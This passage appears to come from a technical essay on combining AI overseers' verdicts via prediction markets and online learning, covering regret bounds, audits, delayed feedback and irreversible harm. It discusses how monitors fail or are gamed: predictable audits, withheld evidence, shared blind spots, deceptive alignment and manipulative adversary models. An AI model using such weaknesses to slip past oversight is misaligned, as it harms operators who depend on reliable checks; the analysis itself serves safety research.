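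Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, gives another reason to prefer the logarithmic rule. Suppose an overseer who knows a lot about databases bets that an action is harmful *if* it touches production data. Under the logarithmic rule, this bet doesn't change the estimated chance that the action touches production data. With three or more possible outcomes, no other market scoring rule has this property. Allowing such combined bets also doesn't cost the operator more. Ten yes-or-no questions about an action have 1,024 combinations of answers, so the cost is 100 × ln 1,024, or about 693, the same as for ten separate markets. However, computing the prices can become very slow.

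The market maker pools reviewers' judgments only if the reviewers learn from earlier prices or have limited budgets. If all 20 reviewers have plenty of points and stick to their own views, each resets the price to its own estimate, and the final price is the last reviewer's estimate. Hanson's rule requires participants to show that they can cover their possible losses, so a reviewer with 20 points could move the price from 0.5 to no more than 0.59. Hanson also assumes that someone can later verify the outcome without much controversy, which is premise 1. A market settled without an independently verified outcome needs a different argument for honest reporting.

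### What the link with online learning covers

The market maker's price formula has the same form as exponential weights. A price is proportional to e^(*qᵢ*/*b*), while a reviewer's weight is proportional to e^(−η*Lᵢ*). More generally, Chen and Vaughan (2010) prove in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that any market maker with a cost function, a bounded loss and prices that move smoothly gives a learning rule with a regret bound.

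Their proof builds the learning rule by simulating a market. For the panel, the simulated market has 20 contracts, one for each reviewer.

1. After each action, a simulated trader sells the market maker a small amount ε of the contract on every reviewer that was wrong. Reviewer *i*'s contract then has the quantity −ε*Lᵢ*, and its price is the reviewer's weight. With the logarithmic market maker, these are exponential weights with a learning rate of ε/*b*.
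2. The market maker pays about ε times the total weight on the wrong reviewers, which is ε times the aggregator's expected loss on that action. Because prices move during the trade, this is off by at most ε²φ/2, where φ measures how fast prices respond to trades.
3. Over the whole run, the market maker's worst-case loss is the most it could owe on any contract minus the money it has collected. This comes to ε(*L* − *L*\*), or ε times the regret, apart from the error in step 2.
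4. If the market maker can never lose more than *B*, then regret ≤ *B*/ε + εφ*T*/2, and the best choice of ε makes this √(2*B*φ*T*).

For the logarithmic market maker, the bound is 2√(*T* ln *N*), or about 346 extra errors for 20 reviewers and 10,000 actions. The direct proof gave 122, so deriving the bound through the market makes it almost three times as large. The market derivation is useful for explaining which learning rules correspond to which markets.

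Chen and Vaughan show that markets with convex cost functions correspond exactly to a class of rules called *follow the regularized leader*. Before each action, such a rule chooses the weights *wᵢ* that make

*w*₁*L*₁ + … + *w_N L_N* + *R*(*w*)/η

as small as possible. Without the *regularizer* *R*, this would be the easily exploited follow-the-leader rule. *R* is a penalty for concentrating the weight, and it keeps the weights from jumping.

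The scoring rule determines the penalty. The logarithmic rule gives a penalty based on entropy, which leads to exponential weights. The quadratic rule gives one based on squared weights, which leads to online gradient descent. With 20 outcomes and *b* = 100, a quadratic market maker can lose at most 95 points, compared with 300 for a logarithmic one. But Chen and Vaughan's regret bound for the quadratic rule is *N*√*T*, or 2,000 extra errors in the running example.

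It would be easy to infer from this that the price in a market of 20 reviewers comes close to the best reviewer's forecasts. The theorem doesn't show that. Chen and Vaughan, in *Connections Between Markets and Learning*, warn that the traders do not correspond to the experts:

| In the market | In the learning problem |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Expert |
| Price of an outcome | Weight of an expert |
| Trade | Loss |

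In a market on whether one action is harmful, the "experts" are therefore the two outcomes, harmful and harmless. The 20 reviewers only supply the trades. The 69.3-point limit caps what the operator pays the reviewers, but it doesn't protect against a wrong price. The operator pays most when the price is right. If an action is harmful, the operator loses 68.3 points at a final price of 0.99 but gains 160.9 points at a final price of 0.1, and at that lower price any cutoff above 0.1 allows the action.

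### Traders that bet by the Kelly rule

A different result does compare the price with the best trader. It comes from Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, and it requires an assumption about how traders bet. The *Kelly rule*, which comes from the theory of gambling, chooses the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. If the price is *m* and a trader believes the probability is *p*, it stakes a fraction

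(*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

of its wealth on the event when *p* is above *m*, and (*m* − *p*)/*m* against it when *p* is below. Here no market maker provides a subsidy. An auctioneer finds the price at which the bets on the two sides balance, and wealth only moves between traders. Each trader takes the price as given and ignores its own effect on it.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the balancing price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose two overseers each have half the wealth, and one gives a 90% chance of harm while the other gives 30%. The price is then 0.6. The first stakes three-quarters of its wealth on harm, and the second stakes half its wealth against it. If the action is harmful, the first ends up with 75% of the wealth and the second with 25%. If it is harmless, they end up with 12.5% and 87.5%. These are the probabilities that Bayes' rule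 would assign to the two overseers, with their starting shares as priors.

The regret bound takes three steps, with log loss as the measure of error.

1. A trader's wealth is multiplied after each event by the probability it gave to the truth, divided by the probability the price gave to it.
2. If a trader starts with a share *wᵢ* of the total wealth, it therefore ends with *wᵢ*e^(*L* − *Lᵢ*), where *L* is now the log loss of the price and *Lᵢ* that of the trader.
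3. No trader can own more than all the wealth, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives *L* ≤ *Lᵢ* + ln(1/*wᵢ*).

If 20 overseers start with equal wealth, the price's total log loss exceeds the best overseer's by at most ln 20, or about 3, over a run of any length and for any sequence of outcomes. Exponential weights has the same bound for log loss because the traders' wealth is proportional to *wᵢ*e^(−*Lᵢ*), which makes the market equivalent to exponential weights with a learning rate of 1.

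Keeping the price's log loss within 3 of the best reviewer's only loosely limits the number of wrong decisions. Suppose the best reviewer gives 99% to the right verdict on 9,950 actions and 1% on the other 50. Its log loss is about 330, so the price's log loss is at most about 333. If the operator blocks whenever the price is above one half, each wrong decision adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the price's log loss. The bound therefore allows up to 480 wrong decisions. The small-loss bound allowed about 70 when the best reviewer made 50 errors and the operator had tuned the learning rate accordingly.

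The proof only requires the trader in the comparison to follow the Kelly rule. The others may bet however they like, provided nobody can lose more than they have. But the guarantee doesn't cover a good forecaster that bets badly. A reviewer that is right 99% of the time and stakes everything on each verdict will lose all its wealth at its first error, much as under the halving rule. A Kelly bettor also loses everything if it gives probability zero to something that happens. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that when an accurate forecaster bets badly, a less accurate Kelly bettor can accumulate the wealth and make the price worse. They suggest offering Kelly betting as an explicit option in markets.

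Many real gamblers stake only a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a trader bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief has moved part of the way towards the market price. The three-step argument, together with the convexity of log loss, then gives a regret bound of ln(1/*wᵢ*)/λ. At λ = 0.2, the bound for 20 equal traders rises from 3 to 15. In a simulation of 100 traders with λ = 0.2, the price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled near one half, because recent outcomes affected the price more than older ones did.

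Language models do not reliably choose Kelly stakes. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models bet fictional coins, always at even odds, on whether six other models had answered mathematics and logic questions correctly. Stakes did carry information about confidence. Of the 170 bets of at least 40,000 coins, 168 were right. But bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time and those of 1,001 to 10,000 were right 76% of the time, a difference that would hardly change a Kelly stake. The models made many bets at once and their balances grew, so the comparison with Kelly stakes is rough. Prediction accuracy was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

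An operator can avoid depending on the models' betting skill by asking only for their probabilities and placing the Kelly bets for them. The market is then only bookkeeping, which any implementation of exponential weights could do. A separate market is worth the added complexity only if the overseers use prices to learn from one another or choose where to stake their limited points. Even then, trading can't supply knowledge that none of the overseers has, which is a particular concern when they are similar language models.

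### Hubinger's proposal

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, uses the market as an analogy for a way to train AI systems. The aim is a model that predicts what a person would conclude after hearing every relevant argument. The training involves two models, a predictor and an adversary, and a human. For a yes-or-no question such as "Is this action harmful?", it works as follows:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the human will eventually answer yes.
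2. The adversary writes an argument meant to shift that estimate as far as possible.
3. The predictor makes a new estimate with the argument in view, and the exchange repeats until the estimates stop changing.
4. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final estimate.

The predictor is rewarded for how close each of its estimates is to the human's final view, and the adversary is rewarded for how far its argument moves the predictor. After training, the operator keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. The predictor acts as the market maker and its estimate as the price, while the adversary acts as a trader that profits by moving the price. If the price is stable, there should be no argument left that would change the human's mind.

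Both models must be *myopic*, meaning that each considers only its reward for the current step. A far-sighted adversary might push the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 with a misleading argument and then down to 0.2 by refuting it, for a total movement of 1.1. Giving the whole truth at once would move it only 0.3.

Hubinger compares the proposal with *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Debate shows the human the best case for two positions, while market making should account for every argument that might persuade the human. The adversary can also question earlier versions of itself and expose their lies, which would remove the reward for lying. The main claimed advantage is that myopia may be easier to check. In debate, an inspector has to determine whether a model's planning extends beyond the current debate. In market making, any planning beyond one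 step is a warning sign. Checking for it could help prevent *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims after deployment.

Commenters on the post raised several objections, including that a person whose mind no longer changes may still be wrong. Hubinger grants that false arguments might convince people more than true ones. An early argument might even persuade the person to ignore all later ones.

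Another objection concerns questions too large for the human to check. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers, and the human can add only two at a time. In a debate, an honest debater can point to the half of the list where the opponent's total is wrong, repeat this within that half, and reach a checkable error in about ten steps. In market making, the human must be able to reach the answer from the arguments, which takes about a thousand additions. Hubinger replied that the arguments could include the predictor's own answers for each half of the list. If those answers are right, the human can check the total with one addition. The commenter objected that the human would then be trusting answers nobody had checked, and that two false answers could each be used to justify the other.

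The same commenter doubted that training would converge to the truth. If the predictor is right from the start, the commenter argued, the adversary can't change its prediction and gets no reward. The adversary would do better by varying its arguments at random, so that the predictor can't predict which ones the human will have read. Hubinger answered that an adversary that considers its effect on the predictor's training is not myopic in the intended sense, but conceded that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that kind of myopia.

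The proposal has no regret bound, so evidence for it has to come from experiments. Traders do not carry wealth from one question to the next, so none gains influence by having been right. The predictor is judged against the human's final view, which it can match perfectly while being wrong about whether an action is harmful.

### A first test with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version with no human in the loop. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and a second copy wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible. The first copy then answered again. The exchange ended after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The study compared the accuracy of the first and final answers.

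They used 16 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Meta's Llama 3 family. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0, the Scruples collection of everyday moral dilemmas, and the commonsense and justice parts of a benchmark called ETHICS. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS commonsense | ETHICS justice |
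|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 model-test combinations and fell in 22. The largest gain was 20.1 points, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the justice questions, and the largest loss was 3.5 points. Most of the benefit came from the Qwen models. The other two families had 25 gains and 20 losses, and Llama's average on TruthfulQA depends heavily on one model that gained 17 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy on four of the five tests.

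Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but are still uncertain enough to change their answers. The data support this only loosely, since the largest Qwen model gained 13 points on the moral dilemmas. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point. Comparing results with a model's first answer doesn't show how much of the gain came from the adversary's arguments and how much from another chance to think.

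The experiment reveals little about a panel of overseers. The same model played both roles in every trial, so the trader had no knowledge or training that the market maker lacked. Every question had a known answer and only two options. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both participants acted in good faith and did not test adversarial participants. Yet the trader's instructions rewarded any argument that moved the probability, whether or not the argument was true.

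## When the right answer is seen late, rarely or never

The rules so far require the losses to be known after every action (premise 1), but in real oversight they seldom are. A test suite may take an hour to run, human auditors have time to check only a small share of the actions, and nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done. Each gap requires a change to the aggregator and leads to a different regret bound. All the bounds assume that whoever reports the losses does so honestly.

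### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose the software agent proposes 99 more actions before the tests on the first one finish. The operator can run 100 separate copies of exponential weights in rotation. The first copy decides on actions 1, 101, 201 and so on, and the second decides on actions 2, 102 and 202. Each copy receives the outcome of its last action before it decides again. *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019) describes this construction for a fixed, known delay. It also describes an extension called BOLD, which runs independent copies when delays vary unpredictably.

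Each copy handles 100 actions and has a regret of at most about 12, so the total is at most about 1,224, ten times the bound of 122 for immediate outcomes. In general, a delay of *D* actions gives

regret ≤ √((*D* + 1) *T* ln *N* / 2).

The copies don't share what they learn, but no rule can do much better in the worst case. An adversary can send the actions in batches of 100, with each reviewer either right about a whole batch or wrong about all of it. The aggregator learns nothing about a batch until the batch is over, so it gets only 100 chances to learn from 10,000 actions, and each wrong choice of reviewer can cause 100 errors.

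Joulani, György and Szepesvári found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in stochastic ones, where outcomes follow fixed probabilities. If the reviewers' error rates are steady, waiting 99 actions for each outcome adds on the order of 99 errors, however long the run.

### Random audits

Some outcomes only become known through an *audit*, a costly check that reveals whether a decision was right. Learning theorists call the problem of learning from a limited number of such checks *label-efficient prediction*. Suppose the operator audits each action with a probability of 5%, or about 500 of the 10,000. The aggregator runs ordinary exponential weights on the audited actions, with a learning rate suited to 500 actions, and does not change the weights after the others.

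On the audited actions, regret is at most √(500 × ln 20 / 2), or about 27. Because audits are random, the aggregator and every reviewer make on average 5% of their errors on audited actions. Expected regret over the whole run is therefore 20 times as large, or at most about 547. For *m* audits on average, the bound is

regret ≤ *T* √(ln *N* / (2*m*)).

The usual form of the bound is *T* √(2 ln *N* / *m*), which gives 1,095. It uses a looser inequality than the one that gave 122, so 547 is the fairer number to compare with 122. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) proves matching upper and lower bounds for a fixed number of audits, so better algorithms can't remove the need for audits.

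The same scaling applies to the small-loss bound, and a good reviewer makes audits go further:

| Audits out of 10,000 actions | Regret bound for any panel | Regret bound if the best reviewer makes at most 50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 122 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 274 | 54 |
| 500 | 547 | 137 |
| 100 | 1,224 | 473 |

The bound on regret *per action* depends on the number of audits, not on the length of the run. With 500 audits it is 5.5% of all actions, whether there are ten thousand actions or ten million. A 1% bound takes about 15,000 audits, which is impossible in the running example but practical for an operator with ten million actions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also proved that regret per action can shrink to zero if the number of audits grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of actions, but this result describes the very long run. The logarithm of a million is about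 14, and with 14 audits the bound is 33% of all actions.

The audits have to be unpredictable, because if an attacker or a reviewer can tell which actions the operator will audit, errors on those actions no longer represent errors on the rest. The audits must also cover blocked actions, for example by running those actions in an isolated copy of the system.

An audit is more useful before the action runs, because the operator can still act on the answer. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) proves a regret bound of 2*T*² ln *N* / *m*² for such audits when there are enough of them. With 2,000 audits, the bound is about 150 extra errors, compared with 274 when the audits happen afterwards.

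The operator can also choose audits according to how much the reviewers disagree. If all 20 reviewers agree on an action, its outcome can't change their relative weights. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, therefore concentrate audits where the weighted experts disagree. In a simulation with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, their method had only slightly higher regret than a forecaster that saw every outcome, with far fewer labels. In the worst case, the method has to audit a constant share of the actions to keep regret as low as with full information. It also has a safety drawback, because an error shared by every reviewer produces no disagreement. Skipping such actions doesn't affect regret, but the operator may never discover that even the best reviewer is bad, so it helps to reserve some audits for unanimous verdicts.

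### A budget for consulting overseers

Having 20 reviewers check 10,000 actions takes 200,000 model calls. An operator who consults only five reviewers per action cannot score the other 15, even when the outcome is known, because they never voted. To correct for this, the operator can choose the reviewers partly at random and divide each observed loss by the probability of having consulted that reviewer. If a reviewer has a one-in-four chance of being consulted, each error the operator sees counts as four, so the reviewer's total equals, on average, its true number of errors.

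For *M* consultations per action, Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, give a regret bound of order

√((*N*/*M*) *T* ln *N*).

Leaving constants aside, consulting five reviewers instead of all 20 doubles the regret bound. It has a larger effect on how fast the bound grows as reviewers are added. Going from 20 reviewers to 1,000 raises the bound from about 245 to about 2,600 with five consultations per action, but only from 122 to 186 when every reviewer is consulted. No algorithm avoids this faster growth. *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, proves that when the operator sees only the loss of the one reviewer it follows, regret can be as large as order √(*TN*) under any strategy.

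A budget may instead limit how many reviewers the operator can retrain. In *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints*, Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues (2026) train the *M* experts that could plausibly turn out best and follow the one among them with the best guaranteed performance so far. If each expert's own regret grows with the square root of its training rounds, total regret is of order √(*NT*/*M*), up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the operator knows how fast each expert learns and that outcomes come from one fixed distribution, which is not true when an attacker changes tactics.

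### Blocked actions

With random audits, missing outcomes are spread evenly over all actions. But when blocking an action hides its outcome, which outcomes are missing depends on the aggregator's own decisions. If reviewers that block network calls hold most of the weight, the aggregator will block nearly all such calls and rarely get evidence that they were harmless. Spam filters have the same problem, since few people check their spam folder.

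Learning theorists call this *apple tasting*, after a taster who must decide which apples to try and learns nothing about the ones thrown away. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, adapt exponential weights to it with two changes:

1. The aggregator allows every action with a probability of at least η = √(ln *N* / (2*T*)), or about 1.2% in the running example, even if all the reviewers want to block it.
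2. When an allowed action reveals its outcome, the aggregator divides the reviewers' losses by the probability with which it allowed the action. An error seen on an action that had a 2% chance of running therefore counts 50 times.

The regret bound is 3√(*T* ln *N*), or about 519. This is roughly four times the bound for full information, but both grow in proportion to √*T*, so regret per action still shrinks towards zero without any paid audits.

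The drawback is that the aggregator, by design, runs some actions that every reviewer flags as dangerous. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and all 20 reviewers would block every one of them, about 12 run anyway. In the theorem, these 12 errors count the same as any others. Whether an operator can tolerate them depends on premise 2.

The two kinds of mistake also affect learning very differently. Raman and colleagues restate a conversion by Helmbold and others, who introduced the apple tasting problem. It starts with a deterministic rule that, with full information and one perfect reviewer on the panel, would allow at most *M*₊ harmful actions and block at most *M*₋ good ones. It turns this into a randomized rule for apple tasting that makes at most *M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋) expected mistakes over *T* actions. If *T* is 10,000, allowing up to four harmful actions adds four to this bound,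 but blocking up to four good ones adds 400, because nobody sees the evidence that would correct those blocks.

If one reviewer is perfect, the operator can use a more trusting rule and allow an action whenever any reviewer with a clean record would allow it. This rule never blocks a good action, since the perfect reviewer would allow it. Its only mistakes are the dangerous kind, where a harmful action runs. Because the action ran, the operator sees the mistake and drops at least one reviewer, so there can be at most 19 mistakes.

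Randomizing matters more here than with full information, where always siding with the heavier group at most doubles the mistake bound. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that the best predictable rule has a mistake bound of order √(*T*(*k* + ln *N*)) for large panels, where *k* is the number of errors by the best expert. The paper's argument for why predictability hurts applies to the running example with *k* = 100, split into ten phases of 1,000 actions. In each phase, a different reviewer is the only one that votes to allow anything, and every action the aggregator allows turns out to be harmful.

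If the aggregator allows at most 100 actions in some phase, all the actions it blocked in that phase may have been harmless. It would then have made 1,000 mistakes in that phase alone, while the lone reviewer would have made at most 100 over the whole run. If the aggregator allows more than 100 actions in every phase, it makes more than 1,000 mistakes by allowing them. An attacker who can predict the aggregator can always bring about one of these two outcomes. The randomized rule of Raman and colleagues would make at most about 619 mistakes on average when the best reviewer makes 100.

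Apple tasting assumes that allowing an action reveals whether it was harmful. But a planted vulnerability may stay hidden for years, while a person can investigate a blocked action immediately. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) describes this reverse case, in which the player tastes only the apples it discards. The bound of 519 applies with the roles exchanged. The aggregator must block at least 1.2% of the actions at random, about 122 in all, and have someone investigate them. An operator who can investigate blocked actions thoroughly gets the same guarantee without running anything the reviewers unanimously consider dangerous.

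### Delays without a limit

Rotating the copies works only if every outcome arrives within a limited time. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied what happens when delays keep growing. They wanted to predict the results of computations too large to run, using the results of smaller ones.

Their counterexample uses fair coins. The forecaster predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third 100 times and so on, and learns how each coin landed only after making all its predictions about it. The best possible forecast is always 50%. Yet if the comparison group includes one gambler who always says heads and another who always says tails, the forecaster's regret never becomes small relative to the number of predictions. The latest coin accounts for at least nine-tenths of all predictions, and one gambler gets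 all of those right. In squared error, the optimal forecaster loses 0.25 per prediction and the luckier gambler averages at most 0.10, so average regret is at least 0.15 after each coin.

The gap is wider for yes-or-no oversight. Suppose one reviewer allows everything, another blocks everything, and batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 actions each depend on their own unresolved question, such as whether a widely used software library is compromised. If a fair coin toss decides each answer, any aggregator makes about 5,556 errors on average over the 11,111 actions. The reviewer who is right about the largest batch makes at most 1,111. Average regret is therefore at least 40% of all actions, although no aggregator could have done better.

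Garrabrant and colleagues considered giving later predictions less weight, so that each coin counts about equally. This works against the gamblers in the original example, but the failure returns when batches grow even faster. Their algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters on sparse, independent subsequences of their predictions, so one lucky coin no longer counts thousands of times.

EvOp eventually matches any forecaster in its pool that makes the best possible predictions on some subsequence, provided all those outcomes eventually arrive. This guarantee requires a stricter version of premise 4, in which some overseer is *optimal* given the available information, not just better than the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues call their bounds on how long convergence takes "very, very weak" and describe EvOp as a first step rather than a practical algorithm.

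### One decision and no outcome

If outcomes never arrive, the aggregator can't learn from records. It can still look for the safest way to combine verdicts, given what it doesn't know about the reviewers. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) studies this problem for a single decision and two experts who each recommend one of two actions.

They use the word regret in a different sense. They compare an aggregator with an omniscient one, which sees the experts' private information and knows how it relates to the truth. Regret is the largest possible difference between the two aggregators' chances of being right. It doesn't shrink over time, because there is only one decision.

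With no assumptions about how the experts' information is related, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.5, and ignoring one expert is enough to guarantee 0.5. To see why, suppose a deletion is harmful only if the account and the database belong to different customers. One expert sees only the account and the other sees only the database. Neither can do better than guess, so their verdicts are worthless, yet someone who saw both would always be right.

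The guarantees improve if the experts' information is independent once the truth is fixed. Tossing a coin whenever the two disagree then has a regret of 0.25. Without randomness, the best guarantee is 0.5. It improves to 1/3 if each expert also predicts the other's recommendation and the rule follows the better predictor. If the two experts are equally informed, following either one gives a regret of about 0.172. Their predictions of each other's recommendations can lower this only to about 0.167, and only if neither expert ever gives the same recommendation for different signals. So with two experts, asking each to predict the other's recommendation is a poor substitute for seeing outcomes.

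Pan and colleagues assume that experts report truthfully, and suggest ensuring this by paying them once the true state is revealed. The aggregator can decide without knowing the true state, but the payments still require learning it later.

### Markets settled by evidence

A market maker needs an outcome to determine who gets paid. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling the market with evidence that the traders submit. Its main example is which language model is better at a task, with test questions and answers as evidence. For a panel of code reviewers, the evidence might be a test that reproduces a suspected vulnerability or one that shows the code resisting an attack.

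The market closes once it has *K* pieces of evidence. It then draws the winning outcome at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(θ*ᵢ*/τ), where θ*ᵢ* is the share of the evidence supporting outcome *i*. The temperature τ sets how closely the draw follows the evidence.

Payments follow Hanson's logarithmic rule, except that the scale *b* falls as good evidence accumulates. Scores are negative, so a trader who lowers *b* without changing the price always earns something. A trader whose evidence lowers *b* from 100 to 90 expects to earn about 6.9 points when the price is 0.5 and about 0.6 when it is 0.99. The operator's maximum loss is still 69.3 points.

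Unlike traders in an ordinary market, traders here can change the outcome they bet on. One trader may therefore hold several different beliefs about how the market will settle, each correct for a different choice of what to submit. Suppose *K* is 100, and a reviewer holds ten pieces of evidence of harm and expects the rest of the evidence to be evenly split. At a temperature of 0.1, the market has about a 73% chance of settling on "harmful" if the reviewer submits everything and about a 50% chance if it submits nothing. The reviewer can therefore choose which evidence to submit to suit its bet.

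Hossain and colleagues prove that withholding evidence can change a trader's beliefs about settlement, summed over the outcomes, by at most the withheld share of the *K* pieces divided by the temperature τ. Raising the temperature therefore limits manipulation, but it also weakens the link between evidence and outcome. At a temperature of 1, the ten pieces move the probability only from 50% to about 52.5%. But at that temperature the market settles on "harmless" 27% of the time even if all 100 pieces point to harm, so an honest price can never rise above 73%.

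They reply that the operator can ignore the lottery and count the evidence, as long as traders have a reason to submit all of it. That is a good answer if the evidence is sound, but the theorem covers only withheld evidence, not fabrication. To check authenticity, Hossain and colleagues propose a language model as judge, whose rulings traders can stake money to dispute. The market would then need at least one overseer whose verdicts someone can check.

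### Consensus as the answer key

An imperfect answer key can still rank reviewers correctly if its errors don't depend on what the reviewers said. Suppose a human auditor checks every action and is wrong at random 10% of the time. Every measured difference in average loss is then 80% of the true one, so the ranking stays the same, and a measured regret of 122 means a true regret of about 153. Scoring reviewers against the panel's own verdict lacks this protection, because that verdict depends on what the reviewers said.

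When reviewers are scored against their own consensus, its errors favor the reviewers that produced it. On the earlier panel, eleven of the 20 reviewers share a blind spot for harmful commands in compressed files. Suppose the other nine, including reviewer 7, judge those commands correctly. The eleven outvote them, and each of the nine is marked wrong every time. At the usual learning rate, the eleven go from 55% of the total weight to about 71% after 14 such commands and over 99% after 100, even though nobody has checked any of the commands.

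In this example, exponential weights keeps regret small, as proved, but the losses measure disagreement with the panel instead of harm. If eleven reviewers had been right and nine wrong, the same process would have converged just as strongly on the correct answer, and the operator would have seen the same numbers.

Markets have the same weakness if they pay traders for predicting one another. Hossain and colleagues contrast their proposal with a previous design that stops at a random moment and pays earlier traders according to how well they predicted the final report. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of that market, meaning no trader gains by deviating if the others are honest. But honest traders who share a blind spot will still agree on the wrong price.

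A few real outcomes are enough to break the circle. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are compressed harmful commands, 500 random audits will include about 50 of them. If the learning rate is suited to 500 audits and the reviewers do equally well on everything else, those 50 errors reduce the weight of each of the eleven reviewers to less than one fifty-thousandth of reviewer 7's.

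## Rare and irreversible harm

If every outcome becomes known immediately, as premise 1 requires, the regret bound for 20 reviewers and 10,000 actions is again 122. Even if the best reviewer makes no errors, the aggregator can allow 122 harmful actions and stay within the bound. Premise 2 therefore requires both that losses fall in a fixed range and that no single loss is ruinous. The second condition is hard to satisfy when an agent can delete data or send money.

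### Charging more for disasters

Assigning a larger loss to disasters changes which reviewers lose weight, but the regret bound still permits 122 disasters. Suppose the operator makes the loss for allowing one disaster equal to the loss for wrongly blocking 10,000 edits. Regret bounds are proportional to the largest possible loss, so the bound becomes 122 times the loss from one disaster.

The small-loss bound is much lower. Suppose the best reviewer allows no disasters and wrongly blocks 300 edits, for a total loss of 0.03 disasters. If the operator knows this total in advance and tunes the learning rate to it, the bound is about 3.4 disasters. Nearly all of that is the ln *N* term, which accounts for the loss incurred while finding the best reviewer by watching the others fail and does not shrink when the best reviewer improves.

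When blocking an action does little harm, the operator can have the aggregator learn only from harmless mistakes. If one of the 20 reviewers is never wrong, the operator can reverse the trusting rule for apple tasting by blocking an action whenever any reviewer with a clean record objects, and having someone investigate each blocked action. Then no harmful action runs, and the aggregator blocks at most 19 good ones.

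If no reviewer is perfect, the operator can still keep the whole panel and let any single objection block an action. This stops every disaster that at least one reviewer flags, even if a different reviewer flags each one. But the false alarms add up. If each of the 20 reviewers wrongly blocks a different 1% of the good actions, the panel blocks 20% of them.

### Right 9,999 times

Past losses also don't measure a reviewer's skill at something that has never come up. Suppose reviewer 7 is right about the first 9,999 actions and wrong about the last, which deletes the customer database and its backups. The other 19 would block the deletion, but each has earlier blocked 300 harmless edits. With a loss of 1 per error and the usual learning rate, reviewer 7 reaches the last action with over two million times the weight of any other reviewer, so the aggregator almost certainly allows the deletion.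 Reviewer 7 still finishes with the fewest errors, and regret is close to zero.

Making the penalty for the deletion 10,000 times as large would help in this case. The 300 wrong blocks would then hardly affect the weights, and the 19 objections would outweigh reviewer 7. But the aggregator would be right only because most of the panel happened to be right. If reviewer 8 alone had objected, the same penalties would have led the aggregator to allow the deletion. To find out which reviewers are good at judging deletions, the operator has to test them on dangerous actions that never run, like the command that Anthropic's research vendor slipped into approval prompts.

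Christiano's imagined predictor exploits the same weakness by using points gained on trivia to offset bad predictions on important decisions. *Online guarantees and AI control* suggests fixing this by also comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself. One modification is a person who consults the predictor but relies on ordinary judgment for the important decisions. On the panel, the equivalent is an extra overseer that copies the aggregator on file edits and reviewer 7 on deletions.

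In the earlier example, the aggregator allowed 30 deletions that reviewer 7 would have blocked, so this extra overseer would make 30 fewer errors than the aggregator. The regret bound for 21 overseers is about 123, which allows this gap. If reviewer 7 votes only on those 30 deletions, the sharper bound for specialists applies and limits the extra errors to about 13, ignoring a constant factor, but losing 13 sets of customer data is still a disaster. Christiano calls the approach unsatisfying.

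### What the guarantee covers after training

A regret bound covers the decisions a system makes as it learns, but developers usually train a system first and then deploy it. Christiano and several critics have argued on AI safety forums about how useful such a bound is once training ends. The debate arose around Christiano's plan for building stronger AI assistants, in which many copies of the current assistant divide up a hard task and developers train the next assistant on the results. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) lists worst-case guarantees first among the plan's major open problems.

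One commenter hoped that an online guarantee would make a system immune to changes in its inputs. The commenter reasoned that total regret can't exceed a bound of about √*T*, so a system that has already reached this bound in training can incur little more regret after deployment.

Christiano answered that the guarantee concerns average performance over a long sequence. A system that stops learning when it is deployed can do arbitrarily badly until someone supplies corrective data, which is generally impossible after a catastrophe. Developers also can't expect to use up the allowed regret in training, because they would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

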